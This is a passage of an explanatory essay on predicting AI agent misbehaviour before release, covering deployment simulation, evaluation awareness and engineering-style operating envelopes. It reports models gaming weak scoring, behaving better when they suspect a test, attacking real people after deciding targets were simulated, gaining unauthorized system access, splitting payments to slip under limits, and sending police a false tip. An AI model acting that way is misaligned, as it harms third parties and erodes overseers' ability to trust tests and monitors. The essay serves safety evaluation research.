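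That would not have helped with calculator hacking. The simulation forecast that its rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A developer who trusted the forecast would have thought the problem almost solved.

The timing also weakens the GPT-5.4 results a little. The researchers first registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release, and those did not significantly beat either rival method. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts beat the older tests convincingly. After seeing the outcomes, however, the team found an error that had made the older tests look worse. Correcting it shrank the advantage to 6 of 9 behaviors (*p* = 0.047), and the researchers say this result should not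 count as confirmation.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any remaining difference between simulated and real rates had to come from the simulated environment. They then swapped in the older GPT-5.2 conversations to measure how much error the change in conversations added. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst estimate would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

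The main suspected cause is the software the researchers used to generate replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. OpenAI has since fixed this. This explanation is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulator more easily than they can predict what users will type. It is also another example of the same weights giving very different results when the surrounding software changes, here in a test designed to copy real use.

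For the typical behavior, the rate also varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next. OpenAI was updating system prompts and making other adjustments during those weeks, so the configuration changed even while the model stayed the same. In Shewhart's terms, this process was not under control, and even a perfect simulation of February's traffic could give the wrong rates for April. The researchers think using only the most recent conversations would help.

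The main study excludes traffic from OpenAI's programming interface (API), ChatGPT Enterprise and the coding agent Codex. It also excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The shop's payments agent would run through the API, so these forecasts don't apply to it directly.

The simulation also stops after one reply, so it can't show how users would have responded to GPT-5.4. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. That result may hold for chat but not for an agent that handles refunds for a week, because customers adapt to the agent. OpenAI found some failures of its long-running model only once staff were using it, and now recommends that evaluations match real runs in length as well as content.

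### Simulating tools, and using public data

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because the agent's tools act on the world. If a shop replays past claims with a new model and leaves the payments tool connected, it pays customers twice. If it disconnects the tool, the agent soon detects that the tool isn't working.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees using Codex. The simulator had access to the original run, a working copy of the code from that time, a searchable database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to live services. A third model was then shown a real run and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them.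 Random guessing would give 50%.

GPT-5.4 was both the judge and the simulator, and the researchers had adjusted the instructions for both roles over eight rounds. A different judge might spot differences that GPT-5.4 missed. Forecasts also matter most when the new model does something its predecessor never tried, and the original run helps less in those cases.

When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding work in simulation, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real use. This shows that the simulated tools are realistic enough for a model whose real behavior is already known. Forecasting a new model's behavior is a harder test. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, and comparing that prediction with GPT-5.5's later record would give much stronger evidence of how well the simulation forecasts behavior.

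Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better. These results are surprisingly good given that the conversations were two or three years old and mostly had no more than two messages from the user.

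The public data predicted behaviors involving tools and long tasks much less accurately. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for six such behaviors than for the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all the dishonest and similar behaviors together, but larger errors are plausible here because short chats contain few situations where an agent could misuse a tool.

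Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies, and compared the result with rankings from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations designed to provoke serious misbehavior. The two methods ranked 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order. One explanation is that ordinary chats may reveal how a model will behave when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest a more cautious explanation, that common faults such as making things up or complying too readily dominate both scores, in which case the agreement is not evidence about rare disasters.

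### Failures too rare for the sample

OpenAI says its simulation can't measure rates below about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

Jones and colleagues estimate each test request's probability of causing a particular failure, so they don't have to wait for it to happen. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest rises in a regular pattern as more requests are tested. The researchers fit a curve to the largest probabilities in a small test and extend it to the number of requests expected after release.

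In a simplified example, the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1-in-100,000 chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a 1-in-10,000 chance. A test of those 10,000 requests would almost certainly produce no failures. If the pattern continues, a million requests will include one with a 1-in-100 chance. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could hold for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

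The curve describes only the kind of requests it was built from. If customers invent a new excuse or the shop adds a tool, the riskiest requests may be worse than anything the curve predicts. The probability of a harmful reply is also much easier to estimate than the probability that an agent will do harm somewhere in a run of 4,000 steps, because the agent's risk accumulates over the run and the harm can happen in many ways.

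Another approach is to test risky situations more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards, as Williams and colleagues propose for future versions of their method. Suppose 1% of the shop's claims lack a serial number, and the agent wrongly pays 1 in 1,000 of those and none of the others. The overall rate is 1 in 100,000. A random test of 10,000 claims would include about 100 without serial numbers and probably no wrong payments. If all 10,000 claims lacked serial numbers, the test would find about ten wrong payments, a rate of 1 in 1,000, and multiplying that by 1% gives the overall rate.

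To do this, the shop has to know which claims are risky. It also has to fill its test with suspicious claims, and an agent that sees only those may work out that it is being tested.

### A setting that exists only in tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's judgment, right or wrong, that it is being tested. It matters for forecasting because it could be present in nearly every test and absent from nearly all real use. If the shop's agent checks identities more carefully whenever it suspects a test, then clean test runs, whether 3,000 or 150 million, bound its failure rate only for the times when it is suspicious.

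Models can recognize most conventional tests. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own runs and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The model labeled 98.9% to 100% of the runs from six groups of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Most of the traditional tests were recognizable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

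Real and replayed conversations look alike because they contain the same kinds of messages from the same users and differ only in the last reply. A model that can identify a test when asked may not have thought about being tested during the run. GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment evaluation in 26.8% of runs designed to detect scheming, but nearly all of those mentions came from one dataset, about sabotaging a safety test. In several of the other datasets, it never mentioned the possibility. The rate in real conversations was 0.018%.

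The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to make tests harder to recognize. *Investigating models for misalignment* describes AISI's harness, which imitates a coding agent's deployment inside an AI company. When AISI ran tasks from its own staff's real use through this harness, three Claude models couldn't reliably tell the results from the originals. But when asked, they could still distinguish the alignment tests from ordinary work. AISI had mostly removed the clues in the environment, but the task was still a clue, because few employees ask a coding agent for work that gives it an opportunity to sabotage the safety of future models.

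Tests of how a model handles dangerous situations may always contain a clue that they are tests, because they include far more of these situations than real use does, and a capable model can notice this. Replayed conversations are realistic because nobody chose them for being dangerous, but for the same reason they rarely contain dangerous situations.

Newer models appear to consider much of the time whether they are being tested. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report from AISI, covers tests of leading models before release. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of cases, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Considering the possibility is different from believing it, and the figure doesn't measure how often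 the model considers it during real work. Taylor and colleagues also conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they expected. This matters for Deployment Simulation because several of its graders rely on reading the model's reasoning.

Test awareness matters for a forecast if it changes what a model does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes awareness from *evaluation invariance*, where a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. An invariant model could recognize every test without making the results misleading. Anthropic reported signs that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the company says little about whether those choices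 became better or worse, or by how much.

Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that Anthropic suppressed some of the internal features that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses to represent fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more, although the suppression may have had other effects too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a quick experiment with a trap that tempts agents to cheat. After peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57% to 53%.

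Fable 5.2 also had the lowest cheating rate across peralice's whole set of traps, at about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, and peralice tentatively thinks it lies and exploits weak scoring about as often as Claude Opus 5.5. If so, the low rate mainly shows that Fable 5.2 avoids obvious traps, and is a poor predictor of the model's honesty elsewhere.

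OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use, so forecasts from those tests would have been too pessimistic. The study covered long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or another obstacle and has to decide what to do.

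Telling the agents they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation measured made a large one. Naming the correct objective had the opposite effect to naming a wrong one. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning. An agent might assume that a test measures whether it can finish the task, and so ignore a warning it would have respected in real work. This could also help explain peralice's result, because the added line told Fable 5.2 that the benchmark was measuring its behavior, which is a strong hint about the objective.

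The experiment shows that a model's guess about the objective can change its score. It doesn't prove that wrong guesses cause the whole gap between tests and real use, because the test situations may also have been harder than the matched real ones. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI is starting to track the gap directly. A developer that has measured the gap for several models could correct its forecasts for the next one, if the gap stays reasonably stable. The difference between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 is a reason to doubt that the gap will stay stable.

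A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to its task by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend treating a harmful action as important evidence of misalignment even if the model reasoned that the situation was a simulation.

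## How do other industries get assurance by controlling operating conditions?

Other industries find out which conditions affect whether a product works, test it across a range of those conditions, and use it only within that range. If conditions leave the range, they stop using it or switch to something safer. This takes much less testing than showing that a product works everywhere, but it depends on choosing the right conditions and noticing when they change.

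### Proving a safe range

A drug factory needs each tablet to release its drug quickly enough, but it can't test every tablet because the test dissolves them. "Quality cannot be tested into products", according to *Q8(R2) Pharmaceutical Development* (2009), the US drug regulator FDA's edition of an international guideline. The factory has to use a process that reliably produces good tablets.

Engineers start with the properties the tablet must have, such as purity, strength and how fast it dissolves. They then look for the ingredients and machine settings that affect those properties, and vary several together because one setting can change the effect of another. In one of the guideline's examples, part of a drug breaks down while damp grains of it dry in a heated chamber. The effect of temperature on the breakdown depends on how damp the grains were at the start, but not on their size.

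These experiments can lead to a *design space*, the combinations of inputs and settings for which the manufacturer has demonstrated good quality. In the guideline's example, more than 80% of the drug should dissolve, and two settings affect this. Setting 2 can be anywhere from 0 to 1.5 when setting 1 is 46, and setting 1 can be anywhere from 43 to 54 when setting 2 is 0.8. These ranges don't establish what happens when setting 1 is 54 and setting 2 is 1.5. The FDA therefore doesn't accept a collection of ranges, each found by varying one setting alone, as a design space. The company can use the exact curved boundary or a smaller rectangle (44 to 53 for setting 1 and 0 to 1.1 for setting 2) that is easier for operators to follow.

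A design space can also be a path over time. For example, a dryer has to bring moisture down to between 1% and 2% over several hours. Impurities form if the grains stay damp for too long, and the grains wear away if they dry too fast. A batch could have the right moisture at the end and still be bad, so the factory has to monitor the whole run.

Results from a small laboratory tank may not hold in a large one, so the company has to justify using them. Choosing variables that mean the same thing at both sizes helps. For instance, if stirring can damage a product, the guideline suggests limiting the shear rate, which is how quickly layers of the liquid slide past each other, instead of the stirrer's speed.

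Once regulators approve a design space, the factory can adjust its process freely within it. Moving outside it counts as a change and normally requires a new review. The company doesn't have to find where the process fails, so the boundary only marks where its evidence ends, and tablets made just outside it might still be good.

The FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) divides validation of a drug manufacturing process into three stages. Engineers design the process, show that the factory can reproduce it with its usual equipment and staff, and then monitor it for as long as they make the drug. For many years, manufacturers commonly treated three successful batches as enough for the second stage. Three successes are almost worthless as a statistical test, because the failure rate could still be as high as 63% by the calculation behind the 3/*n* rule. They can be convincing only if engineers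 already have strong reasons, from chemistry and earlier experiments, to expect the process to work. The 2011 guidance does not set a number of batches and asks manufacturers to understand where variation comes from.

### What a control chart can tell an engineer

The FDA acknowledges that previously unseen kinds of variation are likely to arise even in a well-designed process. Factories often use control charts to detect them.

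Suppose an operator weighs a sample of tablets every hour and plots the average. While the process was stable, these averages had a mean of 500 mg and a standard deviation of 2 mg. The chart has a center line at 500 mg and control limits three standard deviations away:

500 ± 3 × 2 = 494 mg and 506 mg

If the averages follow a bell curve, chance alone puts 0.27% of points outside these limits, according to *What are Control Charts?* from NIST, the US standards agency. That is about one point in 370, or one false alarm every 15 days if the factory runs around the clock.

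If the operator then plots a point at 507 mg, NIST advises assuming that the process is probably out of control and looking for the cause, such as a worn part or a damp delivery of powder. A 507 mg tablet may still be safe, because control limits describe what the process usually does, not what patients need.

She can't be certain that anything has changed, either. How confident she should be depends on how often faults occur. Suppose a typical fault raises the mean to 506 mg, so that half of the affected points fall above the upper limit. If faults affect one hour in 50, 1,000 hours will produce about ten real alarms and three false ones. If they affect only one hour in 1,000, there will be about one real alarm for every five false ones. An alarm justifies a search in both cases, but in the second she should expect most searches to find nothing.

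A process can shift while its points stay inside the limits. If the mean rises by one standard deviation, to 502 mg, the chart takes about 44 points on average to raise an alarm, according to figures from the software company SigmaXL. With hourly samples, that is nearly two days of slightly heavy tablets. Engineers can add tests for suspicious patterns, such as 25 points above the center line followed by five below it. A set of eight such tests cuts the average delay to about ten points, but raises a false alarm every 88 points instead of every 370.

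Tighter control limits miss fewer faults but cause more needless searches. According to *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, Shewhart chose limits of three standard deviations partly because of the cost of needless searches. These limits work less well for counts of rare faults. If samples contain 0.8 faults on average, the count exceeds the upper limit by chance 0.9% of the time, instead of the intended 0.1%.

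### Cars that have to recognize their limits

A carmaker can't control the weather the way a factory sets the temperature of its dryer. It can only choose the conditions in which the car may drive itself. Engineers call these conditions the car's *operational design domain* (ODD), which can include types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. One car's domain might be divided highways in daylight, at up to 108 km/h, without fog.

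The car then has to recognize when it is about to leave its domain and respond safely. Under the widely used levels of driving automation from the engineering body SAE International, a Level 3 car can ask a human driver to take over, but a Level 4 car has to reach a safe state by itself, for example by pulling over.

The time available determines which fallback can work. At 108 km/h, a car travels 30 meters per second. If the driver needs ten seconds to put down a book and take control, the car has to detect fog at least 300 meters ahead. If its sensors can detect fog only 200 meters ahead, the car must start slowing down before the driver takes over. Braking firmly, at 5 meters per second squared, it could stop within 90 meters. But a stationary car in a highway lane is dangerous too, so the carmaker also has to consider where the car will stop.

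### Five conditions for the method to work

Tablet factories and self-driving cars both depend on the following conditions:

- **Engineers know which variables matter.** A factory that has never noticed the effect of humidity won't set a limit on it.
- **They can measure those variables during operation.** A rule against driving on ice is of little use to a car that can't distinguish ice from a wet road.
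- **Behavior changes smoothly between tested points.** If tablets dissolve properly after drying at 60°C and at 80°C, engineers need a reason to believe that they will also do so after drying at 70°C.
- **Someone or something notices a departure in time.** The factory has to find a bad batch before it reaches patients, and the car has to detect fog before driving into it.
- **There is a safe fallback.** The factory can hold back a batch, and the car can pull over.

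If one of these fails, the others can become useless. A car that detects fog perfectly is still unsafe if it has nowhere to stop. Safety is easier to manage in the factory than in the car because tablets can wait in a warehouse while someone investigates, so a two-day delay may cost only money.

Engineers need fewer tests when small changes in conditions cause only small changes in results. The factory can't test every temperature between 60°C and 80°C, but chemistry gives engineers good reasons to expect no surprises in that range, and they can check a few intermediate points. They have much less reason to expect smooth behavior from software. A program might handle every order below 1,000 units correctly and crash at exactly 1,000, because a different piece of code takes over there. When engineers can't assume smooth behavior, they have to estimate reliability by running the software many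 times, which is impractical when failures must be extremely rare.

### Why testing can't show extreme reliability

Designers of aircraft controls and other life-critical systems have often aimed for a failure probability of around one in a billion. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to confirm that a system meets this target. They first treated the software as a black box, giving it inputs and checking its outputs without looking inside.

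If software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. The expected time until testers see a single failure depends on how many copies they run at once:

| Copies running | Expected time to one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure isn't enough for a good estimate, so a proper test would take even longer. Butler and Finelli add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. Hoping for no failures doesn't help much, because by the 3/*n* rule the testers would need three billion flights without a failure, or about 3.4 million years of flying.

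The target is demanding partly because the software handles so many inputs. Flight-control software might handle ten a second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. To keep the chance of a failure during that flight below one in a billion, the chance of failure per input has to be below about 2.8 in a million billion.

Even if testers predict a program's final reliability from how quickly it improves as they remove bugs, reaching the target can take far too long. Butler and Finelli made such predictions with data from six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. For the other five, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

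Separate teams can also write several versions of the program, so that one can take over when another fails. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 flights. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same flight only once in 10 billion. But if 1% of one version's failures also affect the other, both fail about once in 10 million flights, a thousand times as often. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish independence at such low failure rates, so using several versions doesn't avoid the testing problem.

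The argument has exceptions. If a system receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time to one failure falls to 1.3 years. Testing this fast is rarely possible, because systems that receive inputs less often usually do more work on each one, and someone has to check whether each answer is right. The argument is also much weaker for less demanding targets. If a failure every 10,000 hours is acceptable, testers running 100 copies should expect to see one after about four days.

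Requirements for fewer than one failure in a billion hours prompted Littlewood and Strigini to write *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). In the 1993 paper, they observed that developers of the most critical software usually don't rigorously demonstrate that it is as dependable as required.

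A simple calculation shows how little a clean record proves. Suppose a system has run for *t* hours without failing and we began with no information favoring one failure rate over another. The chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is then

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without failure is only 50%. Better evidence would have to come from knowledge of how the system works.

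*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level but also acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler recommend designing systems so that engineers can verify them mathematically and so that their reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities nobody can measure accurately. A mathematical proof can cover every input, but only under the conditions that engineers wrote into the specification.

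### Ariane 5 and the missing flight path

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket flew normally for about 37 seconds, then veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to software that engineers had reused, almost unchanged, from Ariane 4.

The software ran in two identical units, one active and one backup, that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Part of the program aligned the unit on the launch pad but kept running for a while after liftoff. On Ariane 4, this let engineers restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more, and they had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the engineers apparently kept it because they didn't want to change software that worked.

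During the flight, this part of the program calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and tried to store it as a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and the number became too large. The active unit reported an error and shut down, as its specification required. The backup, running the same software on nearly the same measurements, had failed a moment earlier, so the rocket no longer had usable guidance.

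The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and added protection for four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80% and partly because they believed the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against flight-path data. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification.

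They did not meet the condition of knowing which variables matter. The flight path mattered to this unit, but nobody had included it in the range of conditions the unit had to handle. Engineers had rigorously tested the unit for environmental factors, even beyond the levels expected on Ariane 5, but never with Ariane 5's flight path. They could have done so on the ground by putting the unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated acceleration signals, and the Board concluded that this would have exposed the problem. The project also ran many simulations of complete flights, but these used software simulations of the two units instead of the actual hardware.

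The failure was also abrupt, because the program could store 32,767 but not 32,768. Successful flights on Ariane 4 therefore gave no sign of how close the unit was to failing. The unit detected the error at once, but its fallback was to shut down, which was unsafe. The designers had random hardware faults in mind, and a second identical unit is a good defense against those, but not against a mistake in software that both units share. The Board suggested that the units could have kept providing their best estimates instead of shutting down.

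The Board also wanted every mission-critical device to come with a statement of its operating restrictions. Such a statement would have let engineers compare the unit's limits with Ariane 5's flight path before launch.

### An operating envelope for AI

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes defining operational design domains for AI systems, which are the specific conditions in which a system is designed to behave properly. Khlaaf argues that without defined operating envelopes, the risks of machine-learning models have been intractable to evaluate because the models have so many possible applications. With a defined domain, developers and auditors could assess the risks within it and decide which safeguards the system needs.

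For example, the domain of the kettle shop's agent might be handling English-language refund claims under $50, with access to a particular database. An auditor's findings would apply only to that domain, and a shop that wanted to use the agent for something else would know it needed new evidence.

Stettinger's *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems* also draws on operational design domains, to help systems that the European Union's AI Act classifies as high-risk meet the law's requirements. In both proposals, a written domain describes where a system is supposed to work but can't keep it there. A car whose domain excludes fog still needs a way to detect fog and a safe place to stop.

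## Can the operating conditions of an AI agent be controlled in the same way?

A company can keep an agent within the range of conditions it was tested in if the agent has only a few tools and ordinary software limits what each of them can do. This is much harder for a general coding agent with internet access, because the company can't list everything the agent might read or do.

Two agents might be built on the same model. The kettle shop's claims agent has three fixed tools, which look up an order, pay a refund of up to $50, and pass a claim to a clerk. A software company's coding agent can write and run programs, install other people's code and use any website, and it may spend days on one job.

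### Five conditions, two agents

Engineers know many of the variables that affect an agent's behavior, but they can't tell when the list is complete. Experiments have found large effects from harnesses, tools, single paragraphs of a system prompt and summaries of earlier text. Drug manufacturers can use chemistry to decide which settings to test. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models, so engineers discover some variables only after an accident.

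Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) includes two examples of conditions that someone drawing up an operating envelope a year earlier could easily have left out. The company now asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). Testers had told Claude models that they had no internet access when they did, and Anthropic thinks this may have led the models to doubt that the systems they reached were real. Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that a task is solvable, because an agent given an impossible task is more likely to stray outside its scope.

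The variables are easier to measure for the claims agent, because the shop's software can record the exact model version, prompt, tools and payment. But it can't measure whether a customer is honest, or reliably detect when a sentence in a customer's message is really an instruction to the agent.

Developers can fail to check even a simple operating condition, such as whether an agent has internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testing environment should have had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left one open. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of runs that also had internet access, so it did not find the fourth incident, from January 2026, until August. It then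 scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Testing the connection before each run, as Anthropic now requires, would have taken much less work than searching the transcripts afterward.

Neither agent's behavior changes smoothly between tested points. Refund requests can't be ordered on a scale, so a new request doesn't fall between two tested ones as 70°C falls between 60°C and 80°C. Compared with a neutral prompt, an instruction to use tools more made most models in the GAP benchmark less safe but made DeepSeek safer. If one paragraph can shift safety in different directions for different models, passing tests on two requests is weak evidence of how an agent will handle a similar third one.

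The shop can partly avoid this problem by limiting the claims agent's actions instead of its inputs. However strange the customer's message, the payments code won't send more than $50 at a time. If the code also caps total payments at $2,000 a day, wrong refunds can't cost the shop more than that per day unless the code is faulty. The daily cap matters because models have split large transfers to stay under a per-transfer limit. Neither cap helps an honest customer whose claim the agent refuses, so the shop still has to test for such refusals.

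The coding agent has no such short list of possible actions. The tool that runs its commands accepts nearly any command, including one that deletes a database or publishes a password.

Someone or something also has to notice a departure from the operating conditions in time. For the claims agent, a few lines of code can check the order number before every payment. The coding agent needs a monitor, usually another model, that can interpret its actions. After the incidents became public, Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape the test environment in its own evaluations. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

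A monitor that ends runs must raise very few false alarms when the runs are long. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless call in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent. A run of 4,000 harmless calls would then have a 98% chance of being ended by mistake. To keep that chance to 5%, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one call in 78,000. The company could instead pause the run and ask a person, but each run would then have about four needless interruptions. That is tolerable for one agent, but would take a lot of staff time with a thousand.

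The claims agent has an easy fallback, since a clerk can take over and the customer only has to wait. The coding agent can often work on a copy of the company's code, which the company can throw away if something goes wrong. An agent acting in the outside world has no such copy to work on. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Ending the run a minute later would not have recalled the tip. Detecting and reporting it took about two months, a delay that the police called unacceptable.

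### Approving one configuration at a time

Control looks most promising when a company approves configurations instead of models. The kettle shop would fix the model version, prompt, tools and limits on each run, then test that combination. The company with 50,000 possible configurations needed at least 150 million test runs to bound the failure rate of each one at 0.1%, but a shop that permits only one configuration needs 3,000.

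The shop can also release the agent in stages. Suppose it receives 10,000 claims a day and gives the agent 1% of them at random, with a clerk checking every payment. After 30 days and 3,000 claims without a wrong payment, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% go wrong. It then gives the agent 10% of claims, and another 30 days without a wrong payment lower the bound to about 0.01%. Tests before release may use unrepresentative cases, and the agent may recognize them as tests. Staged release avoids both problems because the claims come from real customers. Customers can still learn new tricks later, so the bound holds only while the claims stay similar.

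The shop should retest after changing any part, even if the change seems minor, such as using a cheaper model to summarize old messages. To keep this affordable, it could run the old and new configurations on the same 3,000 past claims, with a dummy in place of the payments tool, and have a clerk read only the cases where the results differ. If 60 differ, the clerk can read them in a day. The shop will also have to retest when the developer retires the model version the shop uses.

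Parts of this are already standard practice. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while Mythos is available only to organizations that apply and pass verification. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions calls them "two configurations" of one model. Anthropic is therefore approving a model together with its safeguards and users. OpenAI did something similar when it withdrew its long-running model and restored access with new safeguards.

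However, developers do not always test the configuration they release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent "without the additional safeguards we apply in production". This is a sensible way to learn how the model behaves if the safeguards fail, but it doesn't measure how often the complete product will misbehave. Tests can also predate the released version. METR (2026) published its evaluation of Mythos 5.2 on the day of release, November 9, but its observations date from September 23 and concern a snapshot that it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". The snapshot may have behaved just like the released model, but strict approval by configuration would require somebody to check.

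### What an evaluation result covers

In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 29, 2026), OpenAI recommends that test reports tie each result to the conditions that produced it. OpenAI asks evaluators to say which claim a test supports and to report the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness, safeguards and budget (including tokens, retries, clock time and cost).

The right harness depends on what the evaluation is meant to show. To find out what a model can do at its best, evaluators should use the strongest harness and largest budget that a capable user would plausibly use. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either one shared harness or a standard set chosen in advance. To test safeguards, they should build the strongest attack that a realistic attacker could carry out within a stated budget.

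An agent's token budget alone can change its test results. In a cyber test by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. A result at 10 million tokens therefore doesn't show the most the model can do, but it can still support approval of a product that stops at 10 million tokens, since the company can enforce that limit.

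Evaluators also have to examine how an agent got its score. OpenAI notes that METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 hours when reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test. When METR expanded its set of tasks and moved to new evaluation software, it reported the change and retested models.

A footnote in the guidance excludes claims about misalignment and about a model's *propensities* (what it tends to do, as opposed to what it can do), both of which matter a great deal here. OpenAI says such claims need more work, partly because a harness that supports longer runs may also change which kinds of unintended behavior occur.

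Extending the guidance to propensities would be difficult. For capability, the cautious choice is the best available harness, because a weaker one makes the model look less able than it is. For misbehavior, no single harness is the cautious choice for every model. DrugAgent greatly raised harmful compliance in GPT-5.2 but left GPT-6-Luna's unchanged on direct requests, and the harness that makes an agent most capable may not be the one that makes it behave worst. The shop can avoid the problem by testing the harness it will use, but a developer that sells the model to thousands of companies cannot test every harness they will use.

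### Where control breaks down

An operating envelope defined in words has no clear boundary. Suppose the shop permits "English-language refund claims under $50". Software can check the amount, and usually the language, but a message that passes both checks might contain a forged receipt, a threat, a point of consumer law or a paragraph addressed to the agent. The shop could give the inputs a clear boundary by replacing free text with a form of ten fixed choices, but that would remove much of the reason for using a language model.

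Even if a company freezes an agent's configuration, what the agent reads can still change. A coding agent might pass every test on Monday, then on Tuesday open a page that somebody rewrote overnight. The company can allow only approved sites, or keep saved copies of them, but the agent will sometimes need the real web to check current documentation or fix a fault in a live service.

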